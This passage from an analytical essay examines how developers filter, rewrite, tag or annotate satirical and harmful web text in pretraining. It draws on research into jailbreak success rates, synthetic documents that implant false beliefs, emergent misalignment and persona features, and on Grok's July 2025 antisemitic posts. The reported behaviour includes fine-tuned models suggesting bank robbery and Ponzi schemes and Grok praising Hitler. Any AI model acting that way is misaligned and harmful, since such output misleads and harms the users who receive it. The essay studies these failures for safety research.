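This version follows the rule just as well and keeps what looks like the central idea. But it no longer mentions rent or hunger, and its lesson is that eating children is wrong, which people in Dublin already believed.

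### A rewriter has to decide what the author meant

The prompts instruct the model to explain why harmful behaviour is a problem, but they include no step for deciding whether the author was recommending it. The rewritten text still implies an answer, because wording such as "a man said" or "Swift pretended" depends on an interpretation of the author's intent.

Of the 200 copies of the left-hander post, 62 are sincere and 138 are jokes. If the rewriter treats the post as literal, it will produce 200 lessons about people who want to expel their neighbours, and 138 of these will correct someone who was mocking that idea. If it treats the post as a joke, it may produce 200 conversations between friends about silly jokes online, and 62 of these will present a real demand for expulsion as harmless fun. Because the software picks formats at random, it may treat some copies as literal and others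 as jokes, but the split will be unrelated to which posters were sincere.

A filter that misjudges a post leaves the training data with too much or too little of some kind of text. When a rewriter makes the same mistake, it adds a false account of the author in the confident tone of a textbook. If the developer trains only on the rewrites, the data no longer contains the evidence that could correct that account.

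Maini and colleagues made more drastic changes to pages they scored 4 or 5, turning them into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. They named this dataset RefuseWeb. Swift's essay gets a 4 or a 5 in the previous section's hand scoring, so it would probably end up in this dataset. The user would ask for help selling infants as meat, and the assistant might suggest a food bank instead. The rewrite would turn the narrator's proposal into a sincere request, and Swift's satire would be lost.

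The same procedure would give *Madame Bovary* the moral voice that Pinard found missing. Flaubert's mirror scene scored 1 when rated by hand, so it belongs with the pages that the team rewrote as lessons. Under these prompts, a parent explaining Emma's joy to a child would have to add that her affair was wrong, whether or not Flaubert thought so. Rewriting might make Mrs Pell's outburst clearer, since "Mrs Pell unfairly disliked left-handed people" shows whose opinion it is. But it also makes the narrator disapprove of her, which the novelist's narrator may not do.

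We don't know how often rewriters make these mistakes. Maini and colleagues did not report testing their rewriter on satire, forum jokes or novels. Their choice of model gives some reason to worry. When they tried LLaMA 3.1-8B as a scorer, it treated a joke about the sun as a "suggestion of self-harm". They rejected it for scoring but still used it for rewriting, where it offered the best balance of speed, fluency and depth. Researchers could test the rewriter directly with little effort by having it rewrite satires whose authors' views are known, then asking people who read only the rewrites what the original author thought.

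### What the rewritten data did for safety

Rewriting did make the models safer by the usual measure, the attack success rate. This is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, as rated by a judge model. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data, then taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because harmless fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse. The table shows attack success rates after the maths training.

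| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewrites of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues made from pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus "moral education" articles made from the dialogues | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. The team explains this by saying that a model needs to have seen harmful material to respond to it properly. Adding rewrites to the safe pages cut the rate by 10.2 points, adding refusal dialogues cut it by another 8.5, and adding moral articles cut it by another 5.1. The paper credits the moral articles with the largest gain, but they have the smallest in its figures. Since the team added each ingredient on top of the earlier ones, the table can't show how much each would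 do alone.

General ability hardly changed. On nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on unfiltered text averaged 42.8%, and the model trained on text with rewrites averaged 43.5%.

These figures are good evidence that rewriting makes a small model less willing to help with plainly harmful requests. They are weak evidence about satire or extremist jokes, because the benchmarks consist of direct requests, and a model could refuse all of them while misreading all the irony in its training data. The model trained without any text scoring above 0 did worst. That filter removes sincere bigotry, but also any mockery of bigots that contains an insult or a stereotype, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two losses.

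### Tags that mark text as unsafe

The same team also tried annotation. They inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random places, only in passages their scorer judged unsafe. The tokens amounted to 5% of the text's length, a rate that gave a lower attack success rate than 3% or 10%.

The model learns to predict the tag along with the other tokens, so the tag's probability works as a running estimate of how unsafe the text is. Maini and colleagues used this estimate in Safe Beam Search, which keeps several partial answers as the model writes. At each step, it checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the remaining answers. Together with the rewritten and refusal data, tags reduced the attack success rate after the maths training to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when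 the team introduced the tag only during fine-tuning.

Tagging leaves every word of *A Modest Proposal* in place, so its irony survives. But the tag indicates only that something nearby is unsafe, and it is the same for Swift as for The Daily Stormer. At a rate of 5%, a 2,000-token passage of the essay would contain about 100 tags. A model trained this way would probably learn to associate the tag with a calm voice proposing atrocities, and Safe Beam Search would then steer it away from writing in that voice for any purpose. This may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it would make the model worse at satire.

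The tag could also teach the model something false about the left-hander post. A scorer that reads only the words can't tell the 200 copies apart, so the model would see tags on all of them or on none. A developer could use different tags for "endorses", "mocks" and "unclear", but someone would have to sort the posts first.

### When in pretraining to start

Developers also have to decide when to introduce such material. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared four schedules in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. One model got the rewrites, refusals and tags from the start. Two began with only safe text and got the rest after 20% and 60% of training, respectively. The fourth got only safe text.

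The best time to introduce the safety material depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, the models that started on safe text and got this material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained on safe text throughout was the least safe. After the maths fine-tuning, introducing the material at 20% gave the best result. With Safe Beam Search, it was best to introduce it from the start, probably because the model then had all of training to learn what the tag meant. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that got the safety material later also saw less of it, although safety did not simply rise with the amount.

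A simple classifier using the model's internal activations also told safe from unsafe web pages more accurately the earlier the safety material began, especially with tags. GPT-4o-mini had labeled the pages on the 0-to-5 scale. If it scored a satire as unsafe, the test would count it as correct to group the satire with the propaganda it ridicules, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the model understands stance better.

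With a delayed start of 20%, the model reads 120 billion tokens before it encounters Swift's narrator or any like him, and many of the ironic texts it then reads have already been rewritten as lessons. Whether this makes a model better or worse at recognising irony is an open question, because the study used the same kinds of direct harmful request as the earlier one.

### A comment in the first person

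A comment can carry more information than a tag. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the harmful documents in the training data and inserted a short first-person reflection into each one, written as the kind of assistant they wanted the model to become. They trained models of 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, the larger on 500 billion tokens.

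They scored about 500 million documents with the classifier from the earlier project and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. The harmful documents contained 27.6 billion tokens, 5.5% of the total. They also annotated an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so that the persona would not appear only beside harmful material. About 10% of all documents received a reflection. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training data.

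Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the reflections using a "constitution" of 35 articles on matters such as dignity, deception and violence, and cited the relevant articles by number. Its instructions are the first among these projects to address stance directly. They tell the model to decide whether a text is "endorsing/normalizing/instructing harm, or merely depicting/discussing/reporting it", and to match the tone of the reflection to the answer. They mention satire only to say that harmful themes in it still need a citation. They give more guidance on fiction, stating that a story can depict conflict without endorsing it, and the accompanying guidelines tell the model to distinguish stories that portray wrongdoing from stories that glorify it.

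Satire doesn't fit either half of that question, because Swift appears to endorse eating children and isn't reporting that anyone does it. A capable model may still recognise the satire, and the project's scoring guide for reflections encourages this by penalising the treatment of "comedy as endorsement". The guide also allows reflections to express uncertainty about ambiguous text, which is an advantage over the school lessons. An assistant can write "I can't tell whether this man is joking", and that will be accurate for all 200 copies of the left-hander post.

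The training setup prevents the tokens after a reflection from drawing on it, so the model learns to continue the document as if the reflection were not there. It learns the reflection separately, as something the assistant might think at that point in the document.

The classifier made many mistakes, but they do less damage when documents are annotated than when they are filtered or rewritten. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, it agreed with that score for 2.7% of them and judged 61% harmless. Typical errors included source code, spam and chemical safety sheets. Annotation added an unnecessary sentence or two to these pages, whereas a filter would have deleted them and a rewriter might have turned a safety sheet into a lesson for schoolchildren. The audit covered only documents scored 3 or more, so it doesn't measure how much disguised bigotry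 the classifier passed as safe.

### Comments written before the cue

Minder and colleagues placed each reflection at a random point in the text and showed the generator only what came before it. The model being trained processes text from left to right, so a reflection that used later text would teach it to comment on content that hadn't yet appeared. But ironists often put the decisive cue late, and a reflection placed before that cue may miss the irony.

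The risk is easy to calculate. The team made insertion points rare at the very beginning of a document, increasingly common over the first 20%, and equally common everywhere after that. If a cue lies at a fraction x of the way through a document, and x is at least 0.2, the chance that the reflection comes before the cue is

P(x) = (x − 0.1) / 0.9

For a cue halfway through, this is 44%. For a cue 90% of the way through, it is 89%.

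The left-hander post is 25 words long and ends "You have all seen what they do to scissors." The joke depends on the last word, which comes after 24 others, so x is 0.96 and, counting by words, there is about a 96% chance that a reflection is written without seeing it. Nearly every reflection on this post would respond to a demand to put people on a bus, perhaps with a vague accusation attached. The generator is instructed not to guess what comes next. Condemning the demand would be reasonable given what it had seen, but would misjudge most people who post the joke.

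Swift's "A Modest Proposal" has cues to its irony throughout, but they get clearer as it goes on. The suggestion that infants make good food comes about a quarter of the way in, and the remark about landlords and parents a little later. The list of serious remedies, where Swift comes closest to speaking for himself, comes about three-quarters of the way through. Minder and colleagues limited annotated documents to 1,920 tokens, less than half the essay's length. If they cut long documents off there, the annotated text would not include the list of remedies.

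In this shortened version of "A Modest Proposal", by a rough count, half of all reflections would come before anyone mentions eating children. Those reflections would be based on a worried man's statistics about beggars and might praise his concern for the poor. About one reflection in six would fall between the recipe and the remark about landlords. The rest would come after that remark, which shows whom Swift was accusing.

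This is partly a worst case, because Qwen was almost certainly trained on *A Modest Proposal* and could recognise it from the first paragraph. It could not do that with a satire posted last week. Some documents also appear several times in the training data, and each copy gets its own reflection at a random point, so a later reflection may correct an earlier one. The model would then learn that the assistant reacts to the same essay with approval, horror or understanding, depending on how far it has read.

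Placing the reflection later helps less with Flaubert. A reflection at the mirror scene would come before any of the disillusion that Sénard pointed to. A later one could draw on more of the plot, but still not on any statement of what Flaubert thought. Here, being able to leave the question open is more useful than having more text.

### How the annotated models performed

Minder and colleagues compared their models with two others, one trained on the same data without reflections and one that learned nothing from documents scored 3 or more. All the models, including these two, then had the same fine-tuning on conversations that the reflection generator had written in the persona's style.

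In one test, the models had to choose which of four actions fitted the constitution, without seeing it. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7% of the time, against 55.2% for the unmodified model. On a separate set of moral dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems, such as hiding fabricated trial results to keep a useful drug available, it picked the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the unmodified model.

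Annotation also worked better than filtering. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the one with reflections scored 37% on the constitution test, the filtered one 30% and the unmodified one 26%; guessing would score 25%. On the dilemmas, models of this size scored about the same, and annotation's advantage appeared only at 3 billion parameters. All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, better than the filtered and unmodified models did.

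The benefits depended heavily on the fine-tuning. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and again at the end. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 12% of the time after the matching fine-tuning and 39% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same prompts. The team trained one model per recipe at each size, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

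None of these tests requires the model to work out the stance of an ironic author. Some of the jailbreaks involve pretence, since they ask the model to play a character without rules, but they measure whether it gives in. The results therefore support using reflections to give a model values of its own, but they don't show whether a reflection that misreads satire does any harm.

One of the smaller experiments is relevant to the problem of late cues. Minder and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with every reflection at the end of its document, where the generator could read all the annotated text. The model did slightly better on the dilemmas, marginally worse on jailbreaks and clearly worse on the constitution test. Moving the comments to the end would let the generator read ironic texts more fairly, but the comments would serve their purpose somewhat less well.

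## Whether models trained on such text learn to endorse what it says

Developers filter, rewrite and annotate ironic text partly because they fear that a model trained on it will adopt the views the text repeats. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of endorsing a view is asserting it in answer to a direct question or acting on it in a task. Continuing a bigoted thread on request doesn't count, since a novelist could do the same without holding those views.

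### Prediction as a guess about the author

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, but the next token depends on who is writing. An ideal predictor would therefore weigh up the possible authors:

P(next | text) = Σ_a P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

Each *a* is a kind of author. P(a | text) is the probability that this kind of author wrote the text so far, and P(next | a, text) is the probability that such an author would continue with a particular token. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so a perfect predictor would have to match it. Nobody programs it into a model, but it is a good guide to what training encourages.

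Suppose that only jokers and believers write the left-hander post, and that believers wrote 31% of the copies, as in an equal mix of the two forums. After "on a bus out of", both kinds of author would write "town" with a probability of, say, 0.9. The model should then predict "town" with a probability of

0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.9

and any other split between believers and jokers would give the same answer. Where a parodist and a believer would write the same words, training gives the model no reason to tell them apart.

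The replies do give a model an incentive to tell the two forums apart. Suppose 20% of sincere posts draw a reply with a time and place to meet, compared with 0.1% of jokes. A model that can't tell the forums apart should assign such a reply a probability of about 6%. One that can identify the forum, perhaps from earlier comments, should assign 0.5% on the joking forum and 12% on the other. This lowers its average loss on whether such a reply appears by about 15%. Developers remove the incentive when they split threads into separate comments, as Dolma's developers did with Reddit.

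The formula has no term for the model's own opinion. The closest thing is the assistant, another kind of author that fine-tuning adds, with a weight close to 1 whenever the text looks like a chat. In the formula, the assistant is separate from the bigots and jokers. But a real model uses the same parameters for all its authors, so learning to predict one can change how it writes as another.

### Three things a model might learn

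A model trained on thousands of posts from the left-hander forums might treat the posts as sincere and tell users that left-handers ruin scissors. This would be the machine counterpart of irony poisoning in people. It might instead learn a separate ironic voice and use it only when a prompt resembles the forum or asks for that kind of joke. Or it might learn the mocking tone of someone who says outrageous things with a straight face. That tone might spread to the assistant, which would then give bad advice on subjects unrelated to left-handers.

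| What the model learns | Asked directly about left-handers | Asked about a headache | Given a thread from the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content, as sincere | Agrees that they are a menace | Gives ordinary advice | Continues the gag |
| A separate ironic voice | Disagrees | Gives ordinary advice | Continues the gag |
| A mocking tone that spreads to the assistant | Answers sarcastically, perhaps seeming to agree | Gives sarcastic and possibly dangerous advice | Continues the gag |

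The last column is the same in every row, so a test like the one with GPT-3 and the Iron March thread can't distinguish between the three. A model could also learn all three to some degree.

A clean experiment would train two identical models on the same claims, written sincerely for one and ironically for the other, and then ask both direct questions about those claims. No published experiment seems to have done this. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes a prompt that could be used to produce the ironic versions, which instructs a language model to make answers "as cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" without changing their core meaning. However, the paper studies how AI judges grade such answers, not what a model endorses after training on them. The other evidence is less direct, and the most useful comes from experiments that keep the content of the training text the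 same and change its framing.

### The same sentences in different frames

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten open models on short replies to everyday events such as a late bus. For each of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable, they trained a separate version of each model on about 340 replies written as if by someone who held that belief. Very few of the replies named the belief.

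The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On types of question not covered in training, such as why an event had happened, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. On factual questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" replies also answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the "capable" replies. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a consistent pattern of responses, not an experience.

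So fine-tuning can teach a model an attitude that its training text implies but never states. Satirists also leave their attitude unstated. But the replies in this experiment are consistent with the attitude behind them, whereas Swift's words contradict his, and a model would have to recognize that contradiction before it could learn what he thought.

The team also presented the same sentences in four ways. Llama 3.1 8B shifted toward the trained belief by 22.0 points when the sentences were its own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in its own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Two other models gave the same order. Across the three models, the Sam version kept 75% to 81% of the effect seen with the model's own replies, and the worksheet version kept 51% to 61%.

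Attribution weakened the effect but left most of it in place, so a phrase like "she thought" probably gives a model only limited protection from a character's prejudice. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgments of Sam more than their judgments of themselves, though only by a few points relative to models trained on their own replies. They also changed their judgments of Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, by similar amounts, as if they had learned a general outlook rather than a fact about Sam. All four frames present the thoughts without rejecting them, so the experiment compares voicing a view with reporting it and does not test the effect of mocking it.

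Replacing some of the training replies with replies expressing a different belief reduced the shift toward the original belief more than replacing them with neutral replies did. People contradict each other on nearly everything in web text, so one forum's attitude should have much less influence in pretraining than a single belief had in these experiments.

### Text that says it is false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested training on text that is openly marked as false. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. One claim was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The models usually behaved as if the claim were true, even on indirectly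 related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and most kept to it when another model argued against it.

The team then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The warnings reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked to judge them, so they could understand the warnings but still learned the plausible claims.

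The experiment shows that fine-tuning doesn't reliably confine content to the context it came from. An ideal predictor would have learned that such claims follow such warnings without changing its other answers. Because the warnings were plainer than any cue a satirist gives, the experiment is the strongest evidence that models can learn ironic content as sincere.

Models are probably more likely to learn to endorse a joke's plausible details than its main point. The proposal to eat infants contradicts almost everything else in a model's training data about infants, so it resembles the inverse cube law, which the warnings did help against. The accusation about scissors is more like the claim about concrete. A model might reject the proposal to bus left-handers out of town and still pick up the idea that they damage things.

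Repetition also matters, since models in these experiments typically began to accept a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported it. Few jokes appear in that many consistent versions, but old stereotypes appear in far more. The experiments also concerned facts, such as a baking temperature, and models might accept false facts more or less readily than demands or values.

Slocum and colleagues also found that models learned the claims equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results. If this holds for web pages generally, a model may not discount a claim much for coming from *The Onion*, though nobody tested a source that readers know to be joking.

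One kind of framing did stop models from adopting the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained models on chats that opened with an instruction saying that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the models no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction at the top of an ordinary document reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model told to play a part can associate the false content with that part and keep it separate from what it says as itself. If so, training is most likely to produce this separation when the text makes clear that the model itself is pretending. Scraped satire doesn't do this, because the one pretending is a writer such as Swift.

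Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found another way to limit the damage. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a tag stating the claim. The training data also included tagged true claims and untagged ordinary questions, which the model learned to answer normally. The model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts, while models trained on untagged documents about a single false claim lost it. The training was meant to make the model believe whatever was in the tag, so it didn't test protection against satire. But the results suggest that a consistent marker works better when the model also sees plenty of unmarked text for contrast.

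### Training on 4chan

Only one of these experiments used real forum text in pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained small models on data containing 0% to 20% 4chan text. Without intervention, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output.

But toxicity was also easier to remove from these models. Prompting a model to avoid toxicity worked better when 10% of its training data was 4chan text than when the data was clean. Steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal activations while it writes, also worked better. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the level of the clean model.

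The most natural explanation is that a model trained on a lot of abuse represents it more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without changing much else. This fits both the idea of a separate voice and the result from Maini and colleagues, whose model trained only on the safest pages gave more harmful answers than one trained on everything.

The experiment provides less evidence about endorsement, because the researchers didn't separate joking posts from sincere ones, and a fall in toxic language wouldn't show that a model had dropped a prejudice it could express politely. The researchers also note that the best proportion of 4chan text in the training data may be different for larger models.

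### What models write when they joke

If a model has learned a separate joking voice, its jokes may contain views that it wouldn't express elsewhere. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models write punchlines for 10,000 harmless joke openings from Reddit whose original punchlines relied on stereotypes. A classifier labelled 54.9% of the models' jokes stereotypical on average, and 59.1% when the researchers told the models to imitate famous comedians.

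Both figures are probably higher than they would be for jokes in general, because the openings invite stereotyped endings. The increase from one to the other is more informative, because both used the same openings. Asking for a comedian gives more weight to authors who write offensive jokes, much as the mixture formula suggests.

Telling the models not to be offensive helped only a little. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 13B, the share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6%, and the share of toxic ones from 48.2% to 46.3%. For the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of stereotypical jokes fell further, from 60.9% to 43.9%, but toxicity barely changed. Jokes that an automatic judge rated more stereotypical or toxic tended to score higher for humour. Dogra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to treat harmful content as a normal part of jokes, not just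 as something to add when someone wants an edgy style.

They also examined satirical headlines that older models had written from serious ones. Stereotypes appeared in 13.8% of GPT-4's satirical headlines, compared with 8.5% of the serious originals. The toxicity figures for this task are hard to believe, because the judge model labelled about 82% of the serious headlines toxic. It may have mistaken unpleasant news for toxicity.

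None of this shows that a model endorses the stereotypes in its jokes. A model that has learned jokes as a genre would write such punchlines and still reject the stereotypes when asked about them directly. Dogra and colleagues didn't ask the models such questions, though a few would have been easy to add.

Research on novels points to a similar conclusion, but with even less evidence. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) compared two versions of BERT, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia and about seven thousand novels. The novels mainly affected how the model generates plausible fictional people. This would help a model attribute Emma's joy to Emma, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model comes to share her opinion of adultery.

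### Sarcasm and emergent misalignment

The best evidence that a mocking tone can spread to the assistant comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI with other kinds of bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

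To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to something interpretable, such as a sarcastic tone. The team trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They then proceeded in four steps:

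1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and measured how much the average activity of each feature had risen.
2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, to see which made it misaligned.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They also subtracted these features from the misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment.
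4. They read the passages that activated each feature most, to work out what it represented.

The most powerful feature responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Three others were directly about sarcasm. One responded to long passages of satirical bad advice, one to sarcasm and satire in reported speech, and one to sarcastic characters in fiction. Three more, which responded to mock instructions on "what not to do", understatement, and scathing reviews, were loosely related to sarcasm. In people's conversations with chatbots, the three sarcasm features responded most strongly to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant.

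Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. The mixture formula leads to the same explanation. Much of the bad advice was cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Satirists and villains are among the authors who write such things, so the easiest way for the model to predict the advice is to give those authors more weight. This also strengthens their other habits, and the assistant then answers questions about money as a villain or a satirist would.

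Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in sarcasm features and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice instead showed more activity in an understatement feature, which would suit a narrator like Swift's.

Their main score may also miss some of the mocking behaviour, because the grader counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new ones before scoring. This is sensible for measuring malice, but a user who takes a satirical answer about medicine literally could still be harmed. The researchers did measure satirical answers separately.

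The experiments don't show that satire in the pretraining data causes misalignment. The fine-tuning data contained bad advice, not satire, and nobody trained a version of GPT-4o without satire for comparison. Such a model might have become just as misaligned through the toxic persona, which had a stronger effect than any sarcasm feature. A few hundred correct answers were also enough to suppress the misalignment.

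### Which documents the features respond to

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kinds of web page behind such features. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of test questions, depending on the model and the subject. Sarcasm features rose in all four models compared with versions trained on good advice. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most in every subject.

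Sarcasm features had a weaker effect when the team added them to the activations of well-behaved models. The table compares the share of misaligned answers each one produced with the share produced by the strongest feature in the same model, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Sarcasm or parody feature | Misaligned answers | Strongest feature in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 11.25% | 62.08% |
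| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10.42% | about 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Irreverent parody | 9.17% | 24.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.42% | 16.25% |

These effects are real, since features chosen at random produced misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. But the strongest features were about other things, such as a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B. Subtracting a sarcasm feature cut misaligned answers from 21.25% to 5% in the Qwen model trained on bad legal advice, but helped much less in Gemma 3. Sarcasm seems to be part of how these models misbehave, but not the main part in most of them.

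The team then scored a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that could cause misalignment. They used an open collection because the companies haven't published the models' real pretraining data. Features for villains and domination responded mostly to documents on a few topics. Sarcasm features responded to irony, mockery and cynical criticism in documents on very different topics and in different genres. The sarcasm features therefore seem to represent a manner of speaking that a model can apply to any subject. This favours the idea that the model learns a mocking tone over the idea that it learns particular ironic claims.

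Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. They used documents from the jailbreak persona in Gemma 3, a feature for rousing calls to collective action in Gemma 2, and one for abusive and controlling language in Llama. They did not use documents from the sarcasm features in this test. For each of the three sources, they selected 1,000 documents, wrote a question to match each document and trained the model to answer with that document.

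This human-written text didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Trained on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Part of this effect came from the method, because questions and answers based on random documents produced misaligned answers 3.96% of the time.

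The difference could come from the format, since the synthetic answers, unlike scraped pages, sound like an assistant, or from something about machine-written text. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant rather than teach it a new one. If so, a satirical essay in pretraining is much less dangerous than a fine-tuning example in which the assistant itself gives satirical advice. Turning a humour forum into questions and answers would create the riskier kind of training data. But nobody has run this test on documents from the sarcasm features, so ironic text may behave differently.

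Changing the pretraining data may not prevent the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its coverage of AI systems. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. The researchers didn't vary the amount of satire, so removing ironic text could still have an effect.

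### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed a code update that it described as "independent of the underlying language model", according to *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), a report by the Los Angeles radio station KOST.

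According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. Dataconomy (2025) lists some of them, including "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". The second matters most here because a bot that copies the tone of the post it is answering will reply to an extremist in his own style, whether he is ironic or sincere.

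*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that xAI had also changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed to such posts as well.

Musk gave more than one explanation for Grok's antisemitic rants. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports that three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The second explanation is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that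 the model had nothing to do with the rants.

xAI is probably right that the instructions triggered the episode, since the posts followed the changes so closely, but wrong to call it independent of the model. None of the published instructions mentions Hitler. To turn "tell it like it is" into praise for him, a model must already have learned that some people who use that phrase go on to say such things. In terms of the mixture formula, the instructions raised the weight of a kind of author that the model had learned from its training data.

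We can't tell from the posts whether Grok learned this voice from sincere antisemites, from people joking about them, or from both. The posts also don't show what the model would have written with its ordinary instructions. xAI could have found out by asking the same model the same questions with and without the added instructions, but its published explanation doesn't report such a test.

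## Choosing between keeping, removing, rewriting and labelling

Nobody has yet run an experiment that would show whether a model trained on jokes learns to endorse their literal claims. Developers are still training new models, so curators have to decide whether to keep, remove, rewrite or label a text without knowing what a model will learn from it, and often without knowing what its author meant.

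### A threshold for removal

Suppose a text repeats a harmful view, and there is a chance p that its author is sincere. Removing it costs R if the author was not sincere, because the training data loses a piece of satire or mockery. Keeping it costs K if the author was sincere, because the model then trains on real advocacy. Suppose for now that the other two outcomes cost nothing. On average, removing the text costs (1 − p)R and keeping it costs pK, so removal is better when

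p > R / (R + K)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to K. Someone who thinks that keeping a sincere demand is four times as bad as losing a joke can set R = 1 and K = 4, which puts the threshold at 20%. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real harm of either mistake.

The table shows the rule applied to three versions of the left-hander post. The first comes from the joking forum, where 2% of such posts are sincere. The second comes from the hostile forum, where 60% are sincere. The third also comes from the hostile forum but cites an invented scissors manufacturer, which lowers the chance that it is sincere to 13%.

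| Post | Chance it is sincere | Cost of keeping | Cost of removing | Better choice | Choice changes if K/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking forum | 2% | 0.08 | 0.98 | Keep | rises above 49 |
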